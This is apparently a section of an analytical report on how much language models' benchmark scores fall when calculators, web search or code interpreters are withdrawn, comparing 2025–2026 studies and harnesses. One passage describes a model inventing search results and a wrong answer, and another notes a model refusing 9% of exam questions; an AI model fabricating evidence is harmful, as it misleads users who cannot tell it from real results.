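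Zhang and colleagues use a narrower measure, the overlap ratio. They take the questions that the model solved with working tools but not with useless ones, and calculate the share it also solved by plain reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, that share was 744 of 780, or 95.4%. The model needed the calculator's results on those 744 questions only because it had entered the calling procedure. The other 36 were the only questions it solved with the working calculator but could not solve either with the useless one or by plain reasoning.

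The procedure seems to lower accuracy by making the model stop too soon. In 297 of its 585 errors, GPT-4.1-mini had made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. When the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer, the model still reached only 82.24%, below its score for plain reasoning. They recovered some of the loss with a small classifier that could require one more step before the model answered. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12% on a separate set of questions, which suggests that a better harness would reduce the loss.

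On HotPotQA the tax was much smaller. GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.06% by plain reasoning and 86.44% with working tools, and its overlap ratio was 56.1% (32 of 57 questions). However, all four conditions used the same passages, so a model without the search tool still had the text. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of losing access to the web.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to current products. Two of the models are open models from 2025, one of them very small, and GPT-4.1-mini was a cheap model even when new. All are well behind the frontier models of 2026, whose developers train them intensively on tool calls. The models could also nearly always solve the problems without a calculator, so having one could improve their results only slightly.

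Distractors in the questions cannot be the main cause of GPT-4.1-mini's lower score with tools. On the GSM8K questions labelled "Base", which appear to be those without distractors, the model scored 93.20% by plain reasoning and 75.40% with tools. That gap of 17.8 points is wider than the average gap of 14.12 points over all versions.

A useless reply does not always hurt performance. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) gave models jigsaw puzzles and a tool whose every call returned the same placeholder. Accuracy peaked at 38% when the calls contained only a choice and an action, and at 66% when they also described the textures of the fragments. Describing a piece in words to write the call may have given the model some of the help the tool was meant to provide. The test used only 50 puzzles, and the paper treats the result only as a sign of the direction. Still, a researcher who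 blanked this tool's output would find a much smaller loss than with the calculator, and might not realise that the model was still benefiting from making the calls.

### The loss as model size

Readers who don't know a benchmark will have trouble judging whether 10 points on it is a lot. Another way to measure a tool's worth is to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to do as well without it.

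Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026) made that comparison in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* They used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that often require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without web search, code execution and a memory tool. The best 4-billion-parameter set-up with tools answered 18.18% of the 165 questions correctly. The best 32-billion-parameter set-up without tools answered 12.73%, so on this test tools made up for an eightfold difference in size.

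The small model with tools got 30 questions right and the large model without them got 21, a lead that could easily be partly luck. The lead also depended on using a version of the small model that Qwen had tuned to follow instructions. The ordinary 4B model with tools got 22, 18 or 15 right, depending on how much explicit thinking the researchers allowed, so it beat the large model in only one of three settings. A small model with tools can therefore beat a large one without them, but these results don't show that it usually will.

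The result is clearer for the large 32B model alone, which answered up to 42 questions with tools, twice its best score without them. Search accounted for roughly 70 to 90% of all tool calls, so most of that gain probably came from looking things up. But the set-ups with tools also had the model switch between separate roles for planning, searching and coding, so not all of the gain is due to tools.

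A tool's worth can be expressed as an equivalent increase in model size. An earlier version of this idea is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, instead of size. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score with a tool. If a model without the tool would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

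They applied it to published results from early tool-using models. Toolformer, a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Toolformer's translation tool did not significantly improve its translations, so the gain there was about 1. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a browser, the estimated gain was around 13 on a set of questions that call for long answers.

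Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. One estimate, for instance, compared Toolformer with GPT-3, which came from a different model family and differed in more than compute. A high value can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test, which makes any tool look very valuable. The measure is meaningless for tasks the model cannot do at all without the tool, such as issuing a refund.

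The measure also fits withdrawal poorly. Researchers trained Toolformer and WebGPT further to use their tools, so the gain compares a model that has both the training and the tool with a model that has neither. When a deployer takes the tool away, the model still has the training.

### What else can change the score

That extra training can distort an ablation. *LLM-I* (2025) describes a system that writes illustrated documents and gets its pictures from several tools, including web search and an image generator. The researchers restricted two related models to search alone. A Qwen3-4B with no training on the tools improved to 75.2, probably because it no longer had to choose between tools. The version trained with all the tools fell from 88.9 to 77.5.

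The same restriction helped one model and hurt the other. The trained version lost 11.4 points, and a deployer who restricted it the same way would lose them too. But some of that loss comes from habits the model formed while using the full set of tools. A model trained from the start with search alone might score higher than 77.5, so that figure does not measure how well a model could do without the other tools.

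The prompt may also still contain instructions for the tool, such as how to format calls or a recommendation to search. A model given those instructions is not in the same position as one that never had the tool. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, formatting alone lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 91.40% to 78.56%, before any tool had failed to respond. It changed Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.60 points, so researchers can't apply a standard correction and have to clean up the prompt and run the test again.

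Taking away a tool often also changes how much work the model does. In its no-tools condition, *AutoformBench* gave each model the problem in a single request, with no compiler feedback and no chance to revise. Models in the other conditions could try repeatedly, so the difference in results measures the value of the tools and of repeated attempts together. To separate the two effects, a researcher could let the model without tools revise its own work until it has used as many tokens as the model with tools.

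*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared harnesses for the coding agent Codex. One harness had the agent stop and report any difficulty before carrying on. This improved its scores on puzzle games but used more tokens in every comparison. The extra thinking may have raised the scores, or the agent may have thought more because it got further in the games and had more to play. The paper recommends looking at performance and resource use together.

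The harness can also have a large effect on scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three harnesses on the same GAIA questions. On the middle level of difficulty, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in the best harness than in the worst when runs affected by a software fault were left out, and 14 points higher when those runs were counted as failures. The plainest harness also had slightly different tools, with a browser in place of the search tool and no text editor, so these gaps may partly reflect the tools. Conversely, if an ablation changes the harness along with the tools, the measured effect of the tools may include some effect of the harness.

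The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. Scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed.

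The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Neither feature gives the model a search engine or a code interpreter.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. With effort at maximum in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With effort set to none, they were 35.2% and 96.7%. A larger budget does not explain the gap either, because the 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

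OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the general point.

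If a researcher tested Astra with a tool in the Provider Adapter harness and without it in the Standard harness, the tool could appear to be worth more than 35 points even if the model never called it. Journalists made this kind of comparison when Astra came out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the improvement between the models was 54.9 points, not 92.1.

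## Web search replaced by what the model already knows

A model that loses web search can still answer from what it learned in training. How often it answers correctly depends mostly on how old the facts are and how much people have written about them. In one recent study, a model without search kept about 60% of its score on a hard browsing benchmark, but no model reached 2% on questions about obscure events of the preceding 90 days.

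### Browsing questions without a browser

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that call for long web searches. A typical question asks for the name of something described by several clues, such as a place of learning that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. People solved only about 30% of the questions, even though they had to search for at least two hours before giving up on one.

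*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without any tools on these questions and on three other benchmarks: BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart; GAIA; and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions. Over 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 and averaged 38.9.

Models differed widely in how much of their score they lost without tools. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0 with tools and 44.5 closed-book, so it kept 61% of its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8 and 20.4, so it kept 29%. Their scores with tools differ by only about 3 points, so a deployer who compared only those scores would not see that MiniMax M2.5 loses 28.5 points without tools and DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses 49.4.

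The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek-V4-Pro because the researchers switched off its extended thinking for the closed-book test, while several other models could reason at length. It might have recalled more if it had been able to work through the clues. The researchers also told every model to make its best guess when uncertain. This benchmark doesn't penalize wrong guesses, but a user who gets a guess in reply to a real question may mistake it for knowledge.

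### One right answer in four attempts

The closed-book scores are also higher than a user's experience would be, because they are pass@4 scores. Each model answered every question four times, and a question counted as solved if at least one of the four answers was right. In general, if a model makes *K* attempts at a question and *c* of them are right, pass@*k* is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random include a right one:

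pass@*k* = 1 − C(*K* − *c*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. When *K* and *k* are both 4, a question scores 0 if every attempt failed and 1 otherwise.

A user normally gets one answer, but pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four answers is right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of questions this way without tools, so its average accuracy was between 11.1%, if it was right only once on each solved question, and 44.5%, if it was right all four times. With tools, its average accuracy on BrowseComp was 60.4%. Without them, it therefore kept between 18% and 74% of that accuracy, and the 61% calculated from pass@4 could be far too high. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the range is 8% to 33%.

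Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, had small models answer factual questions closed-book up to 1,024 times each. Llama-3.1-8B found the right answer at least once for 87.2% of the questions in Bamboogle, a set that requires combining facts. That was two and a half times its score with a single attempt. The right answer was often among a model's attempts, but choosing the most common answer did not reliably identify it, and extra attempts brought only marginal gains under that method.

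Pass@4 is an even looser standard on multiple-choice questions, which make up part of Humanity's Last Exam. If a question has five options, four random guesses include the right one 59% of the time.

### Memorised answers and inference

A model can answer a BrowseComp question correctly without searching if its training text contained the question and the answer, perhaps on a page about the benchmark. It can also infer the answer from separate facts in its training text. If the question gives several clues about a college, for example, the model may identify a college that fits the first clue and check it against the others, even if no page ever put all the clues together.

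*LiveBrowseComp* argues that broad knowledge can be enough to answer questions that never leaked into the training text. A closed-book score can't show whether a model used such knowledge or memorised the answers, and the paper acknowledges that a correct answer does not prove memorisation.

Smaller models show some evidence of inference. Fan and colleagues trained several on a mixture of benchmarks that included BrowseComp. Instead of giving the models the correct answers, they rewarded attempts that matched a model's own most common answer. The models that improved on BrowseComp tended to name a candidate first and then check whether it met all the requirements. Llama-3.2-3B reached 6.2% this way without searching, which is low but well above the score from picking names at random.

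A deployer should care whether a model has memorised a benchmark's answers or can work from clues to a name, because only the second would help with the different questions that users ask. One way to tell would be to write new questions about old facts. A model that had only memorised the benchmark would do much worse on them.

### Search that cannot find the answer

A model can also lose the benefit of search while it still has the tool, for instance if a deployer blocks the domains that hold the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* tested a severe version of this with BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp that comes with its own library of documents, marked to show which ones support the answer to each question. The researchers deleted the supporting documents from the search index and left those that were irrelevant or looked relevant but didn't help, so searches still returned results.

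The table gives pass@4 scores.

| Model | No search | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with the crippled search than with none. MiniMax M2.5 had the most to lose and lost 36.5 points.

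The paper attributes the drop to unhelpful results pulling a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given. That seems plausible, but the instructions probably had some effect too. Models were told to commit to their best guess in the closed-book test, but to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation in the default search prompt. A model following the search prompt might hold back a remembered answer because it had found no page to support it. Repeating the blocked search with the instruction to guess would show how much of the drop came from the documents.

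Either way, a deployer who wants the model to stay useful should remove search cleanly, as the tool-use tax also suggests.

The researchers also found that, for every model, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved. The share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% (GLM-5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time.

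From this, *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents largely use search to confirm guesses. The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but weaker than it seems, because a query that starts in the model's reasoning can still lead to a discovery. A person following a hunch would also search for names that no page had shown them. Checking a guess is also useful, because it lets a model catch wrong ones.

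### Facts from the preceding 90 days

To see how a model does when it has little to guess from, the same researchers wrote 335 new questions. They took candidate facts from six continuously updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They discarded any fact that people could have established more than 90 days earlier, along with famous events and facts that might still change. Writers then built a multi-step question around each remaining fact. Other people checked the answers and threw out questions that someone had solved within 30 minutes or that older pages could answer.

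One example is a question about the title of an art film on diaspora and the search for home, with clues to the names of its two production companies. The film is an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

Without tools, all of the models scored below 2%. With search, 11 models had average scores ranging from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT-5.4), so what the models already knew could account for at most about 7% of even the lowest of those scores. MiniMax M2.5 had the best closed-book score on BrowseComp but came last on the new questions with search.

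With search, models also scored lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, by between 13.8 points (DeepSeek v3.2) and 35.8 points (Seed 2.0). They seem to have relied partly on knowledge stored in their weights to answer BrowseComp, and to have lacked that knowledge for the new questions. Harder questions don't seem to explain the drop, because human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones.

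The result applies to facts that are both recent and obscure, since the researchers filtered for both. They left out famous events partly because developers can add those to a model's weights within days through further training. A model without search might do better on last month's headlines than on last month's short films. A developer that trains a model next year can also include text from the spring of 2026, and that model will then be able to answer some of these 335 questions without search.

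### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Developers publish scores for the stronger commercial models on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools, so the two can be compared. R&D World (2026) compiled the figures below for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI. The others come from DeepSeek's comparison of its own model with competitors, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

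| Model | Without tools | With tools | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 91% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 79% |
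| GLM-5.2 | 40.5 | 54.7 | 14.2 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 | 78% |

All of these models keep most of their score without tools. The points lost can't be attributed to search alone, because "tools" covers more than search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's procedure for Mythos Preview, lists web search, page fetching and code execution. With tools, the model could also work through up to 3 million tokens, with software condensing the conversation every 50,000. Some of the 7.9-point difference may therefore come from calculation or the longer run. According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, DeepSeek's model card does not specify which tools its model had.

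The benchmark also understates how useful search is to most users. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, its creators wanted questions that nobody could answer quickly by looking them up. That rules out questions like yesterday's train times, which are the sort people use search to answer.

Leaked answers could also distort the comparison. In the test with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on such a site. Blocking websites doesn't remove answers from the training text. If the training text contained some, the score without tools would be too high and the apparent loss from withdrawing tools too small.

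Refusals complicate comparisons between models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in one independent test and still scored 53%. A low score without tools can therefore reflect a safety policy as well as missing knowledge.

### Training a model to search its own weights

A developer can change how much a model loses without search by training it differently. The method that Fan and colleagues call self-search trains a model to act as its own search engine. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to the higher rewards. One attempt goes like this:

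1. The model receives a question, with instructions that allow it to call a search engine and tell it to supply the top results as well.
2. It reasons in text about what it needs to find out.
3. It writes a search query between two markers.
4. It writes the "search results" itself, between another pair of markers. No program runs a search.
5. It reasons about what it has just written, repeats the search if necessary, and gives an answer.
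6. The training software compares the answer with the correct one. A right answer in the right format earns 1, a right answer in the wrong format 0.9, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and a wrong answer in the wrong format nothing.

The model makes five attempts at each question, and training then adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. These adjustments use only the reasoning, queries and answers. The researchers found that this worked better than also training on the text of the invented results.

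The intermediate steps can be entirely false. In one example from before the training, Qwen3-32B tried to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It made up search results that named Andrzej Munk as the director of similar films, "searched" for his mother, and produced the name Elżbieta Munk. With thinking switched off, the same model chose Andrzej Wajda and gave his mother as Jadwiga Wajda. The correct answer is Małgorzata Braunek. In ordinary use, such results would be fabricated evidence that a user would have trouble telling from real results.

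Even so, training helped. Across six sets of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% after training in self-search, slightly above the 41.5% of the best comparison model that used Google. But a version trained to reason without imitating search reached 38.6%, so most of the improvement came from the training in general.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained on internal knowledge consistently beat those that rely on external search, but their results support this for Llama and not for Qwen. Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.2% with self-search, while versions trained for use with a search engine scored between 35.9% and 37.7%.

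The researchers then replaced the invented search results with real ones, without further training. With up to three real searches, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 30.2% to 47.9%, so it would keep 63% of that higher score if a deployer removed search again. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 43.1% to 35.5%, apparently because the model had trouble using results that differed from the ones it was used to writing.

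On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, self-search failed almost completely. The researchers tested four trained models on 200 of the questions:

| Model | Self-search only | Real search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 51.0% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for the models to recover the facts from their weights. The method can add facts about the world only by accident, because the model reads only its own text and learns whether its final answer was right. Practice at recall can help the model retrieve a fact that is hard to get out of its weights, but if the fact was never there, practice will only make the wrong answer better organized.

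### Training a model to decide when to search

Other researchers train models to use real search only when they need it. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts by examining Search-R1, a model that earlier researchers had trained with a search engine. Search-R1 searched on every question and got 39.4% right. When it had to answer from its weights alone, it got 27.6% right.

The model used search on every question when it was available, but without it could still answer 70% as many questions correctly. A usage log would therefore be a poor guide for a deployer trying to judge how much the model would lose without search.

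Lin and colleagues propose an alternative, AdaSearch, which trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model practises answering each question both with search and from its weights, and earns a reward for every right answer. The researchers then have it answer each training question several times without search. If its success rate is above a threshold, they label the question as one the model can answer alone. In the second stage, the model learns to predict that label, and to give its reasons, before it tries to answer.

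The finished model first decides whether it can answer without searching, and searches only if it can't. It makes far fewer unnecessary searches than Search-R1, with a small loss of accuracy. A deployer considering withdrawing search could use these decisions, collected over a week of real questions, to get a rough count of how many the model predicts it would get wrong without search.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, reach a similar result with a method called CARL, which doesn't train the decision separately. They add a small component, the critic, which estimates the chance that the model will end up with the right answer. The critic makes its estimate before a tool call, after the result arrives, and after the model has condensed the result into a short note. The training credits each step with the change in that estimate:

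credit = *V*(after) − *V*(before)

In one example, the critic estimated that a model with 3 billion parameters had a 0.32 chance of answering a question before it took any action, and that a model with 7 billion had a 0.71 chance. Searching raised the estimate for the smaller model, so the search earned credit. It didn't raise the estimate for the larger model, which could already answer. Over many such questions, a model learns to skip searches that don't improve its chances.

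Kumar and colleagues counted a question as within a model's own knowledge if the model got it right at least once in five closed-book attempts. Like pass@4, this standard is generous because one correct attempt is enough. On these questions, the trained 7B model used a tool 38.6% of the time and was right 87.0% of the time, while a version of Search-R1 used a tool 82.6% of the time and was right 77.2% of the time. On the remaining questions, where it needed help, the trained model used a tool 97.8% of the time.

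The researchers ran two further tests of what happens when the tools fail or disappear. In the first, they removed the tools and compared the trained models with the originals. The 7B model scored 74.3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 74.2 before training, and 91.4 on school mathematics against 91.6. Learning to use tools had not damaged what the model could do alone on these benchmarks, but neither requires search. Comparing the models on the search questions, without search, would have been a better test of withdrawing it.

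In the second test, the models had to call a tool on 200 questions within their own knowledge, and the tool's output was replaced with something useless.

| Tool output | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Working search | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| A passage about something else | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Garbled text | 78.0 | 69.5 |

These losses are much smaller than those in the test with blocked documents, where models kept less than a quarter of their closed-book score on average. Training may explain part of the difference. CARL rewards a model for discarding unhelpful output, and the harness deletes the raw output once the model has written its note. The questions also differed, because Kumar and colleagues used only those the model could already answer, which were a minority of their search questions. The 7B model could not answer 57% of the questions from its own knowledge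 on the easiest of three search benchmarks, and 93% on the hardest. The test shows that a model can still answer from memory after a bad search if it already knows the answer.

### Whether newer models lose less

Newer models generally do better on the same questions without tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kimi's score without search rose from 19.7 to 25.5 between versions K2.5 and K2.6, and GLM's rose from 21.3 to 23.3 between versions 5.0 and 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos Preview scored 7.9 points lower without tools than with them, while Mythos 5 scored 5.5 points lower. The two models' scores with tools were practically the same.

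DeepSeek's model moved in the other direction. Between the preview of V4-Pro and the 0813 version, its score rose by 5.0 points without tools and by 11.8 points with them, so the loss from removing tools grew from 10.5 points to 17.3. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* describes the new version as built on the same model structure as the preview, so a new architecture is unlikely to be the reason. Training may have made the model better at using tools, and a different set of tools could also account for some of the change.

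So a model that has learned more can still lose more accuracy when search is withdrawn, because the loss is the difference between its scores with and without search, and both are rising. Better search engines also widen this gap. Kumar and colleagues replaced the simple keyword-based search used by their trained 7B model with a commercial search engine. The model's accuracy on the hardest set of questions rose from 30.4% to 45.0% without any change to its weights. Removing search would therefore lower its accuracy by 14.6 points more after the upgrade than before.

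Losing web search also matters more for some subjects than for others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on quiz questions. The models were strong on history, geography and mathematics, and weaker on celebrities, music, films and news. They also did better on older periods than on recent ones. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four could say what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant.

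Some models, including Llama-3.1-8B, also scored about 7 points lower when the same questions were in a language other than English. A deployer who tests the effect of removing web search only in English might underestimate the loss for users of other languages. The questions were multiple-choice and the models were fairly small. Frontier models will know more of the answers, but their scores probably still vary by language.

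Larger models and more training text could in principle fill many of these gaps, including the facts the small models missed on SimpleQA. They can't supply facts that are private, that change from hour to hour, or that did not exist when the training text ended. This last group grows every day a model is in use, so withdrawing search from an older model cuts it off from more facts.

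## Code execution replaced by reasoning in text

Losing a code interpreter often limits a model less than losing search, because the model needs no new facts to multiply two numbers or work through a loop. It can write out the steps that the interpreter would have performed. This works as long as the steps fit in the space available and the model gets all of them right.

### What an interpreter adds

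An interpreter does exact arithmetic, and it can also try thousands of cases in a loop without the model writing anything more.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives an example of such a search. The task is to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, for which a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another fits inside a circle of a particular radius. The model derived an equation in text, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and printed 940. Without the interpreter, it would have had to test the pairs in writing or find an argument that covered them all.

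### A loop traced by hand

Here is a small program, in which `% 101` takes the remainder after division by 101:

```python
x = 7
for i in range(5):
    x = (3 * x + 5) % 101
```

A model can trace a short program without an interpreter. Suppose the program starts with x = 7 and repeats one step five times, replacing x with the remainder when 3x + 5 is divided by 101. The first two steps give 26 and 83. The third gives 254, which leaves a remainder of 52. The fourth gives 161, which leaves 60, and the fifth gives 185, which leaves 84. At roughly 20 tokens a step, the whole trace takes about 100 tokens.

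Changing the 5 in the program to 10,000 barely lengthens the program, but the trace grows to about 200,000 tokens and mistakes become much more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all *t* steps right is *pᵗ*. The number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is therefore about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

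| Accuracy per step | 5 steps right | 1,000 steps right | 10,000 steps right | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 0.004% | practically 0 | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 90.5% | 36.8% | about 6,930 steps |

If a model's error rate falls by a factor of ten, it can feasibly work through a loop about ten times longer. But a model that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps would still usually get this loop wrong.

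A good mathematician would solve this without tracing the loop. Each step multiplies *x* − 48 by 3 (ignoring multiples of 101). By Fermat's little theorem, 100 such multiplications return it to its starting value, so *x* is 7 again after 100 steps, and also after 10,000. A model that uses this shortcut can give the right answer in a few lines.

A model reasoning in text can therefore replace a long computation either by working through its steps or by finding a shortcut. Many programs have no known shortcut. Hash functions, for example, which turn any input into a short fingerprint, are built so that nobody can predict the output without doing the computation.

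### How long models can keep going

The table assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does by giving models a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without reasoning first. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made at least one mistake.

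The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation contained the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted more wrong totals in the history, the models made more mistakes at turn 100. This affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones.

Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem and could do far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are from 2025, so current ones can probably go further.

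*LEAD* (2026) gave models the solution strategy for long puzzles and found that their errors clustered on a few hard steps. An average error rate can therefore be misleading, because a model might get through thousands of easy steps and fail at the first hard one. Isolating the steps from one another improved reliability more than just shortening the context.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, a hash function, through a chain of dependent tool calls in a transcript of 196 steps. The model was weak at exact arithmetic on large numbers, so the researchers repeated each basic operation and kept the most common answer. They present the result as evidence against the pessimistic reading of *pᵗ*, the probability of getting *t* steps right in a row when each succeeds with probability *p*. But repetition multiplies the number of operations, and a harness that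 splits a computation into separate steps does part of the interpreter's job. A model working only in its own text would have less help.

In Chain of Code, a 2023 method that combines the two kinds of execution, a model writes a program, an interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model predicts the results of the rest. The method was meant for lines such as "is this remark sarcastic?", which no interpreter can evaluate. Researchers later trained code world models on records of running programs to predict how each line changes the variables. Such training could lower the error rate per step, but the model would still have to write out a long loop step by step or find a shortcut.

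### Two agents that work with images

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of which problems models solve with and without an interpreter. It covers Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open models that answer questions about images. Both can write Python to edit an image or do a calculation, then continue reasoning from the result. The 15 benchmarks covered photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics.

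The researchers ran each agent normally and then again with instructions that forbade code. For comparison, they also trained a text-only model. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on 53,000 of DeepEyesV2's training examples, which a larger model had rewritten to remove the tool calls. They then used reinforcement learning on another 30,000 problems.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%. However, a deployer who withdraws the interpreter still has only the same agent, not a second one trained to work in text. We can calculate how much each agent kept by itself from the results for individual benchmarks.

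| Share of tool-solved problems also solved by | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Either setting without tools, all benchmarks | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| The same agent with code forbidden, all benchmarks | 85% | 91% |
| Either setting without tools, MathVision only | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| The same agent with code forbidden, MathVision only | 57% | 66% |

On MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, DeepEyesV2 without tools failed 43% of the problems it had solved with them. It also solved about as many problems that it had failed with tools, so its score barely changed, from 28.4 with tools to 28.5 without. The pattern was similar across all the benchmarks. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools turned 9.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong.

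Some of that turnover has nothing to do with tools. Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. It solved about 1,460 questions in its normal run that it missed when code was forbidden, but it had called a tool on only about 36 of them. The other losses must come from chance or the change in instructions. Thyme's 96.0% is therefore weak evidence about what a tool contributes, and DeepEyesV2's loss of 15% probably overstates how much the interpreter contributed to its successes.

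Many of the calls gave the agent little new information. For a question about the material of a glove in a street-food picture, the agent wrote code that only displayed the picture again. Guo and colleagues had another model classify the calls and checked 40% of them by hand. On mathematics and logic, 47.7% of DeepEyesV2's calls mainly confirmed what the agent had already concluded, and 40.4% supplied new and correct information that it used. With code forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems for which a call had supplied such information, counting all the benchmarks.

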